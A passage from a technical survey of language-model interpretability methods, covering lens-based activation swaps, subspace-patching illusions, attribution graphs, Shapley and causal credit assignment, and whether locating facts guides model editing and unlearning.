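Dot products would give the wrong amounts, because the two directions are usually not orthogonal. For example, let $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.6, 0.8, 2)$. The state contains 3 units of the source direction and 1 of the target direction, but its dot products with them are 3.6 and 2.8. After the swap, it contains 1 unit of the source direction and 3 of the target direction, which gives $h' = (2.8, 2.4, 2)$. The swap changes only the part of the state in the plane of the two directions, so the last entry stays the same.

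In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, the model's answer was rugby. The word swapped in was always outside the model's ten most likely outputs before the swap, and it rose into the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

That alone is not very surprising, since the lens's directions are those that tend to make the model say a word. The researchers also tested whether a representation found without the lens would work equally well. They recorded the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split this concept vector into an in-lens part, which was the best approximation they could build by adding positive amounts of 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The in-lens part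 accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping along it brought the target into the top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

These swaps all had the same size, so they compare the two parts' effects per unit of length. If the in-lens part has 6.5 per cent of the squared length, the remainder is about 3.8 times as long in the original vector, so the percentages don't show how much each part contributes at its original length. A related experiment partly addresses this. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. Adding the in-lens part of a concept vector produced reports nearly as often as adding the lens direction itself, but adding the remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

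The remainder could still work indirectly, if later layers detect the concept from it and write the concept along the lens's directions. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap while clamping the relevant lens coordinates to their values from the unaltered run at every position and layer. The remainder's success rate fell from 5 per cent to zero.

This control is weaker than it looks when the concept is also the answer. Near the output, a word's lens coordinate largely determines its logit, so holding the coordinate fixed there could keep the answer from changing, whichever route the model used to compute it. The control is more informative when the model has to use the concept to find a different word.

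### Swaps at intermediate steps

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" takes two steps to answer. At middle layers, the Jacobian lens gives "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts, such swaps made the new answer the top prediction 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

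The "ant" direction might already contain some of the "6" direction, in which case the swap would change the answer without the model working out the number of legs from the animal. To rule this out, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This supports the view that later layers compute the answer from the intermediate word.

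They also built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different questions about it. They subtracted the average over all the concepts and split the result as before, but with 25 lens directions. The in-lens part now held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The table compares the success rates on the two tasks.

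| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: target in the top five | Two-step facts: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| In-lens part of the other vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The remainder mattered considerably more for reasoning than for naming an item. But most of its effect disappeared when the researchers held the intermediate concept's coordinates fixed, even though they left the answer's coordinates free. This is fairly strong evidence that the lens shows content the model uses in such steps. It doesn't show that the remainder is useless in general, since the tests covered only one kind of use.

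How strongly a concept appears in the lens also helps predict whether a swap will work. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another in prompts that asked sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries appeared most strongly in the lens and gave the best results, while number words were weakest on both measures. The model may compute with small numbers in a part of the state outside the lens's directions, or the direction for the word "three" may differ from the one the model uses for the quantity.

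### Readable at two words, used at one

The "Texas" in the table of readings from Gemma-3-4B-it came from the last position, the word "is", where it ranked first at layer 25. Zahedi and colleagues found that it is also readable at the word "Dallas", where it enters the Jacobian lens's top five at layer 6, while "Dallas" itself still ranks first. Over the 25 questions about U.S. cities that the model answered correctly, the state became readable at the city's name from a median of layer 7 with the Jacobian lens and layer 22 with the logit lens.

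To find out which copy the model uses, they tried to change the answer by editing each one. Their swap differs slightly from the one above:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,|h \cdot d_o|\,d_n$$

The edit removes the state's component along the old word's unit direction $d_o$ and adds $s$ times as much along the new word's unit direction $d_n$. The experiment used $s = 4$ and also included questions about cities elsewhere in the world, where the intermediate word is a country. The table shows how often the model gave the new capital.

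| Edit | U.S. cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| State or country at the city's name, Jacobian-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| State or country at the city's name, logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| City at the city's name | 65% | 85% |
| State or country at the last position | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The same swap at "is", the last position, changes the answer to "California". So the "Texas" that the lens shows at "is" seems to appear too late for the model to use it in finding the capital, although it looked like an intermediate step.

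In a different experiment, Zahedi and colleagues located the layer at which the information moves from the city's name to the last position. They copied one whole state at a time from a run about Oakland into the run about Dallas. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the state at the last position changed it only from layer 25 on. They call this boundary the handoff. After it, the last position already contains the needed information from the city's name, so changing the state at the name can't affect the answer. On simpler prompts that asked directly for a country's capital, the handoff came at about layer 22.

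The successful swap at the city's name is stronger evidence than the failed swap at the last position. The failure could mean that the model doesn't use the state's name there, or that it uses the name along a direction the lens doesn't provide. The copying experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because copying a whole hidden state carries over the capital as well as the state's name. The swap at the last position did change the output to a state, though not to a capital, which fits the view that no later layer looks up the capital from that copy of the state's name.

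For questions about world cities, swapping the country at the city's name redirected 98 per cent of the answers, so the model doesn't seem to rely only on having memorised which capital goes with which city. The readings at the last position could suggest that it does, because the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier for 77 per cent of these questions. The order in which words become readable at one position is therefore a poor guide to the steps the model takes, since it may have taken some of them at another position.

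### Why the two lenses suit different edits

Logit-lens directions worked badly in the swaps at the city's name, but they are better for another purpose. Zahedi and colleagues also pushed the state at the last position towards a word $w$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,d_w$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the push is as long as the state. On four tasks, logit-lens directions made the chosen word the top prediction at least 90 per cent of the time from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while Jacobian-lens directions did so only from layers 22 to 30 onwards.

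The result was reversed for swaps at the word the question was about. Replacing one country with another, such as France with Japan, along the Jacobian lens's directions made the model give the new country's capital for 73 per cent of pairs at layer 20. Replacing one product with another made it give the new product's company for 45 per cent at layer 21. With the logit lens's directions, these swaps succeeded for 2 and 16 per cent of pairs at the same layers. The two lenses' directions for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8, rising to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

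Zahedi and colleagues explain the difference by what each direction represents. A logit-lens direction is already in the format of the output, so the residual stream can carry it to the last layer almost unchanged. A Jacobian-lens direction is an input to further computation in later layers, which usually turn it into the word. The Jacobian lens's averaging may also contribute, because it includes effects on all later positions, while a push at the last position can only affect the prediction there.

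A component's share therefore predicts different effects of editing its write, depending on the lens. A large logit-lens share for "Paris" at the last position suggests that strengthening the write would make the model output "Paris". If the component instead has a large Jacobian-lens share for "France" at an earlier word, changing the write there could alter the information passed from that word to later ones. Finding no effect from an edit along one lens's direction doesn't rule out an effect along the other's.

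### Words that patching finds and the lens does not

On antonyms and English–French translation, swaps with either lens succeeded for at most 7 per cent of pairs. But replacing the whole state at the word with the state from a prompt about another word made the model give the new word's antonym or translation 80 to 88 per cent of the time, so the state held the information and the model used it.

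The Jacobian lens mostly failed to show it. Zahedi and colleagues found that at layer 4, the lens ranked an antonym or translation word only about 200th at its own position, but it ranked a country first or second at its own name from layer 1. They also copied in a new state at layer 12 and ranked words by how much they rose in the lens's reading. The new country was among the top five in 65 per cent of cases, while the new word ranked about 1,100th on the antonym task and 2,100th on translation.

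Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower at layer 4, with correlations of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translation. For example, the dictionary lists 24 senses for "flat" and one for "decorative". The lens's averaging may explain this, since a word with many senses may have few consistent effects until the context selects a sense. In this model that seemed to happen around layer 16, which leaves few layers before the handoff. A swap along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded for only one of 100 antonym pairs. Replacing "undue" with "rural" gave the correct antonym, "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20.

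The opposite caution applies to the study's findings on step-by-step reasoning, because the model may not use the answers that a lens can read. When asked to reason before answering, the model often had the right answer as the top word at some position before it wrote any reasoning. This was true of about nine in ten correctly answered single-fact questions, and of 39 to 63 per cent of multi-step questions. Plausible wrong answers ranked first for at most 5 per cent of these questions. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer was no more readable than a wrong one. Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this part of the study, so we don't know whether the model uses the early answers. Their experiments cover only single-token words, a few prompt formats and, apart from a small pilot, one 4-billion-parameter model.

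### When an intervention misleads

Changing a direction and seeing the expected change in the answer is not conclusive either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch along one direction can create a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use. For states $h_A$ and $h_B$ from two runs, such a patch gives

$$h_B' = h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

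where $v$ has length one. Two things can make this patch effective. The states must differ along $v$, and later computation must respond to $v$. Normally we would assume that both are true of the same feature, but $v$ can get them from two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, so it varies between prompts but nothing later responds to it. The other is dormant, so later components would respond to it but it hardly varies on ordinary prompts.

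Their smallest example is a network that returns its input. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and computes the output as $2h_2 + h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, because $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning always zero. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces exactly the output for input 5 while leaving $h_3$ unchanged, because it uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs to activate $h_2$.

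MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 on the indirect-object task. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but the original study of the circuit found no significant contribution from it. They looked for a direction that encodes the position of the names, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the preference for the correct name. Values above 100 mean that the preference reversed on average.

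| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, one direction had a large effect although the whole activation had a slightly negative effect, and most of the direction's effect vanished when the researchers removed its disconnected part. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so there the researchers removed the part of the direction that the name movers' queries ignore, which hardly changed its effect. The residual-stream direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention.

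They found the same pattern as in the MLP when they patched facts in the largest GPT-2, and showed that such patches closely resemble a common method of editing facts by changing an MLP's weights. This could explain why such edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The edit still works, but its success is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

### Whether this is an illusion

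Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to calling these results illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural differences between states can lie partly along directions that later computation ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. They think the patches reveal facts about how the network represents information.

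The supporting example is the small network. Its third number plainly carries the input, so the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ should pass any sensible test. Removing the part of this direction that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct direction.

However, the drop occurs because the vector is shorter than the unit length the patching formula requires. Rescaled to that length, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ gives the hidden state $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, which is the full effect. But removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and rescaling gives the same vector, so that direction also passes. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the doubts about the test but not the claim that it rejects the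 faithful direction. In a real MLP layer, which writes to hundreds of dimensions, removing the disconnected part doesn't reduce every direction to the same one.

Wu and colleagues also note that the patches in MLP layers made GPT-2 choose the other name at most 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a task, so a single one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues' experiments with facts are a better reply, because those patches did change the model's answers.

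It is harder to tell whether the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel. If it does, patching only one would break the cancellation, and the MLP's small total effect would hide both. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't exclude this for any one layer, but consider it unlikely. They could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence of anything the layer had learned. The two sides largely agreed that further checks were needed. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

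### Checks on a successful edit

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned edit with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that if we divide a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole:

$$e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}} \approx e_{\text{whole}}$$

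The effect of a part can therefore exceed the effect of the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. For the MLP in layer 8, the effect of the rest would be about $-8 - 46.7 = -54.7$ per cent, which is approximate because the later layers are not linear. Even the effect of the residual-stream direction exceeds that of the whole, by 17 points, so it probably overstates how much the direction normally contributes to the model's output.

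Training often produces such an excess. Distributed alignment search usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the effect grows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on film reviews had three times the effect of the whole state just before the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared across the models they tested.

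The comparison doesn't reveal every misleading edit. In the network with three hidden numbers, the misleading patch changes the output by 4, as much as a patch of the whole state does, so it also helps to check how the state varies on ordinary prompts. On those prompts the second hidden number is always 0, but the patch sets it to 2.

The Jacobian lens's directions exclude one source of error by construction. If no later layer ever responds to a direction $n$, then $J_l\,n = 0$, and for the lens direction of any token $t$,

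$$v_t \cdot n = u_t \cdot (J_l\,n) = 0$$

The lens direction thus has no component along $n$, so a swap can't involve a fully disconnected direction. The swap could still involve a dormant direction, or separate signals that normally cancel.

For the Dallas questions, swapping the state's name at the city succeeded about as often as copying the whole hidden state from a prompt about another city. The copy inserted only values the model had computed itself. Random edits of the same size never gave the new capital. These results make it less likely that the swap worked through an artificial route, though similar success rates can't prove that the swap and the copy reached the answer through the same later components.

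## Choosing the unit and dividing credit among several components

Saying that a particular head supplied "Texas" assumes that a head is the right unit to credit. Researchers have also credited whole layers, single neurons, directions in activation space, and features that a second network learns to detect. The attribution can change with the unit, even for a single run of the same model.

Suppose three heads in one layer add +5, −4 and +0.5 to the logit of "Texas" minus the logit of "Illinois", and the only active head in the next layer adds +2. The second layer contributes more in total, 2 against 1.5, but the heads with the largest positive and negative contributions are both in the first layer. Ranking by layer and ranking by head are both correct, because a layer's share under direct logit attribution is the sum of its heads' shares. But a small total can hide large contributions that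 nearly cancel, and a researcher who looks inside only the layers with large totals would miss them.

Heads and neurons have separate writes by design, but how a write divides among directions depends on which directions are chosen. For example, if a write is (3, 1) and the score for "Texas" is the sum of the two numbers, the coordinate axes get shares of 3 and 1, while the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) get shares of 4 and 0. Anyone who credits a direction therefore needs a reason for choosing that set of directions over another.

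*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also gives reasons to avoid the ready-made units. Heads and MLP layers do many unrelated jobs across different texts, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation for this mixing is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Circuit Tracing* instead uses a learned set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

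### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream $h_l$ at one layer, and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones:

$$a_l = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_l h_l), \qquad \hat{y}_l = \sum_{k \le l} W^{\text{dec}}_{k \to l}\, a_k$$

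Here $a_l$ lists the activations of the features at layer $l$, and $\hat{y}_l$ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. Training reduces the squared error of the imitation and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token.

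A cross-layer transcoder feature can stand for a computation that the original model carries out over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1. The merged version is easier to follow but can lose part of the mechanism. In the layer-by-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

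To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a version of the model in which contributions add up exactly. Features replace the MLPs, while the attention patterns and normalisation factors stay at their recorded values. Error nodes supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

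$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that run only through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For example, a Texas feature might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Dallas feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a feature for "state", and −0.3 from an error node. Its input is then 2.5.

A lens's score is also linear in the residual stream once we fix its normalisation factor, so the same formula could divide a reading among features if we replaced the target's input weights with the lens's direction. This would credit features at other words, because an attribution graph traces a write at "Dallas" through the attention heads that carry it to "is". Direct logit attribution gives that write no share of a reading at "is".

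### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues made such a graph for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs begin with too many nodes to read, so an algorithm first removes those with little influence on the output. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" activate features related to Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas group and the capital-naming group both promote "Austin", partly through a group of features specific to that word. The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

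The researchers tested the graph in the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for saying "Austin", but hardly affected the capital-naming group. The model then named other state capitals. When they inhibited the capital-naming group, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they activated California features from a prompt about Oakland in place of the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

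These results support the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but some parts of the tests are weaker than others. The interventions hold activations at chosen values across a range of layers, so the direct effects within that range automatically match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions and usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such a test can show that a group of features can move the answer in the predicted direction, but it may overstate how much the group matters in ordinary use.

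### How well the replacement matches the model

The replacement reproduces the original output exactly only because its error nodes make up any difference. Without them, a replacement using the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same top token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. This figure leaves out the easiest cases, because the test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

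Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on the output they can trace back to the prompt. In one example, they could trace 61 per cent with the cross-layer transcoder and 37 per cent with separate transcoders for each layer. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, and the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

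The researchers also tested the graphs' predictions with interventions. A feature's influence along all paths predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output did, which is a reason not to rely on direct attribution alone. The graph's estimates of influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When the researchers perturbed both the replacement model and the original, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs seem more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

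Graphs built with frozen attention also don't explain why the model attends where it does. Asked in a multiple-choice question what year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced "B" to a feature that is active after the label "(B)" in the question, but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because the important step was choosing where to attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them.

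In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that lets outside researchers build graphs for open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

It is less clear that the learned features are the right units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Features also tended to be more specific in larger transcoders, so a researcher using a larger one might divide credit for the same word among more features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists instability between training runs as a problem with sparse autoencoders, a closely related way of learning features. If a feature appears in one run but not the next, the credit assigned to it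 reflects the transcoder as well as the model.

### When two heads share an output

Even with an agreed unit, there may be no single number for how much each component contributed. The two cases from activation patching are examples. If the components are heads A and B and the output is 1, either head is enough to produce that output in one model, while both are needed in the other.

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
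|---|---|---|
| Output with both heads | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one head | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |

The effects of the single ablations add up to 0 in the first model, as if neither head had done anything, and to 2 in the second, twice the output. Real models contain both kinds of case. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 Small reduces performance only slightly because other heads take over. In contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "36+59=" depends jointly on separate routes that Ameisen and colleagues found for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the approximate size but getting the last digit wrong.

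The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, always divides the total exactly. We add the components one at a time, record how much each one changes the output, and average over every possible order. With two heads, and $v(S)$ for the output when only the heads in $S$ are present, A's value is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

If either head is enough, this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. If both are needed, it gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Head B gets the same, so the credits add up to 1 in both models.

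But we can't tell from a Shapley value of ½ whether removing the head would do nothing or destroy the output, which an engineer would need to know before editing the head. That depends on the interaction between the heads, the term $\gamma$ in the earlier patching formula, which is −1 when either head is enough and +1 when both are needed. Reporting $\gamma$ next to the Shapley values would distinguish the two models. With more heads, though, there are interactions among every pair, every three and so on. Even the exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of components, and GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. In practice, one would have to estimate the values from a sample of the orders. The values also depend on what replaces an absent head, just as ablation results do.

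### What actually caused this output

The Shapley value averages over situations that never occurred, such as B working without A. If we want to explain one particular run, we may care more about what happened in it. The causal model that McGrath and colleagues use lets us apply a definition of actual causation by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. His definition concerns yes-or-no events, such as whether the model prefers "Texas" to "Illinois".

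In one version of Halpern's definition, a write caused the event if replacing it would have prevented the event while some chosen set of other components kept their original values. Holding no other components fixed tests for a total effect, and holding all of them fixed tests for a direct effect. Halpern also allows any choice in between. When several writes have to change together to prevent the event, the group is the cause, as long as no smaller part of it would have been enough.

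Each head is a cause by itself when both are needed, but only the pair is a cause when either is enough. Halpern and Hana Chockler also defined a degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the component. Each head's responsibility is 1 when both are needed and ½ when either is enough, so this measure separates two cases that the Shapley value treats alike. However, responsibilities don't add up to the output.

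The difference is larger with backup heads. In the earlier toy network, one head writes 4 and a backup adds 2.8 only if that write is missing. The first head adds 4 if we include it first, and raises the output from 2.8 to 4 if we include it second, so its Shapley value is $(4 + 1.2)/2 = 2.6$. The backup adds 2.8 if we include it first and nothing if we include it second, so its value is $(2.8 + 0)/2 = 1.4$, which is 35 per cent of the credit, even though it wrote nothing on the run being explained.

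Under Halpern's definition, the first head caused the preference, because the output falls to zero if we remove that head and keep the backup at its original value of zero. The backup was not a cause, since replacing its write with zero would change nothing. This seems the better explanation of the original run. But for an engineer who plans to remove the first head, the backup's ability to supply 2.8 matters more, and the definition doesn't measure it.

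A yes-or-no definition also works poorly when many components each contribute a little. If 40 heads each add 0.1 to a preference of 4, all 40 must be removed to eliminate it. Only the whole group is a cause, and each head's responsibility is 1/40. That description is fair, but it doesn't single out any particular head.

### Whether locating a fact tells us where to edit it

Engineers often want an attribution so they can change the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive idea that they should edit a fact where the model stores it, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

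They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising that adds noise to the subject's name and then restores a few neighbouring MLP layers. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that returns. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.47, the tracing effect would be about 51 per cent. They then used ROME, which changes a single weight matrix in one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. They measured success by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

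Edits did not generally work better where tracing effects were larger, although they should if facts are easiest to edit where they are stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

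ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This left little variation to predict, which may have made it hard to find a relationship between causal tracing and editing success. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Success then varied more within layers, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance. The link was clearest when they edited the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

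Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. An edit elsewhere can then override what the original layers supply. They still consider causal tracing informative about where a model carries a fact during a run, but they see finding the best place to intervene as a different problem.

Inferring a location from a successful edit is no safer than the reverse. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked 16 heads from which a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that the 16 heads had a special role in truthfulness.

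Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers, but edits to random sets of 16 often did too. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits were just as effective, though none of the five heads had scored well with the classifier. As with the trained patches that Makelov and colleagues studied, a successful edit shows that the heads can control truthfulness, but not that they normally do.

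### Replies from editing and unlearning

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation can help if it targets the right step. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they confirmed that updating only the components chosen by causal tracing and similar methods often worked no better than updating the whole model. They suspected that choosing components by their effect on the output favours those that extract a fact and put it into words. Editing those components could leave the fact available by another route.

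They therefore looked for the MLP layers that add the fact to the subject's representation. For athletes, these were the layers where a classifier quickly got better at identifying the person's sport. For a broader set of facts, they used path patching to find MLPs that influence the answer through the extracting components. Edits limited to these layers held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in a multiple-choice format, or retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the rest.

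Guo and colleagues asked a somewhat different question from Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer. Guo and colleagues also measured whether the old answer could return, which could easily happen after an edit at the wrong place, even if that edit had changed the answer. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) likewise accepts that tracing alone doesn't identify the best layer to edit, but finds that combining tracing with tests on the weights helps to remove information about particular people from models that process images and text.

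In all these studies, nobody knows for certain where the model stored the information. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they split into six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the models' answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the correct weights, it erased the details well and resisted those attacks.

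An accurate location can therefore be very useful. But these weights were scattered individually through most of the network, so no list of heads or neurons would have described them. Ordinary training also doesn't assign each fact its own weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that, across three unlearning methods, models with more disentangled representations lose less of what they should keep. Where facts share weights, even knowing exactly where they are stored may not make it possible to change one without affecting the others.

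### Distributed computation and small causal cores

Some behaviours do appear to depend on very few parts. In the true-or-false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, one or two neurons accounted for most of the preference for the right verdict. Lindsey and colleagues found a similarly narrow dependence in a rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the predicted last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

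The evidence for distributed computation is at least as good. Facts in GPT-J appear at many different layers, and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads. Attribution graphs show how gradually relevance can decline from one part to the next. The table shows the results of pruning one graph, for a made-up acronym, to different sizes. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph explains.

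| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes explain more than half, and the next 209 add only 0.29. A researcher could fairly call this a small core or a computation spread over hundreds of features, depending on how much of it they want to explain.

The size of a core also depends on the comparison. In the true-or-false experiments, the comparison excluded anything the model did the same way for both statements in a pair. A few neurons may determine whether the model answers "true" or "false" even if it needs thousands to process the sentence and produce a verdict. Noise in a subject's name disrupts much more of the computation, so restoring the answer may require much more of the network.

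Finally, the size of a core can depend on the unit. A single cross-layer feature may stand for writes by many neurons in several MLP layers. If such a feature controls "Texas", it is correct to say that one feature produced the reading, but an engineer who wanted to ablate it in the original model would have to change all those layers.
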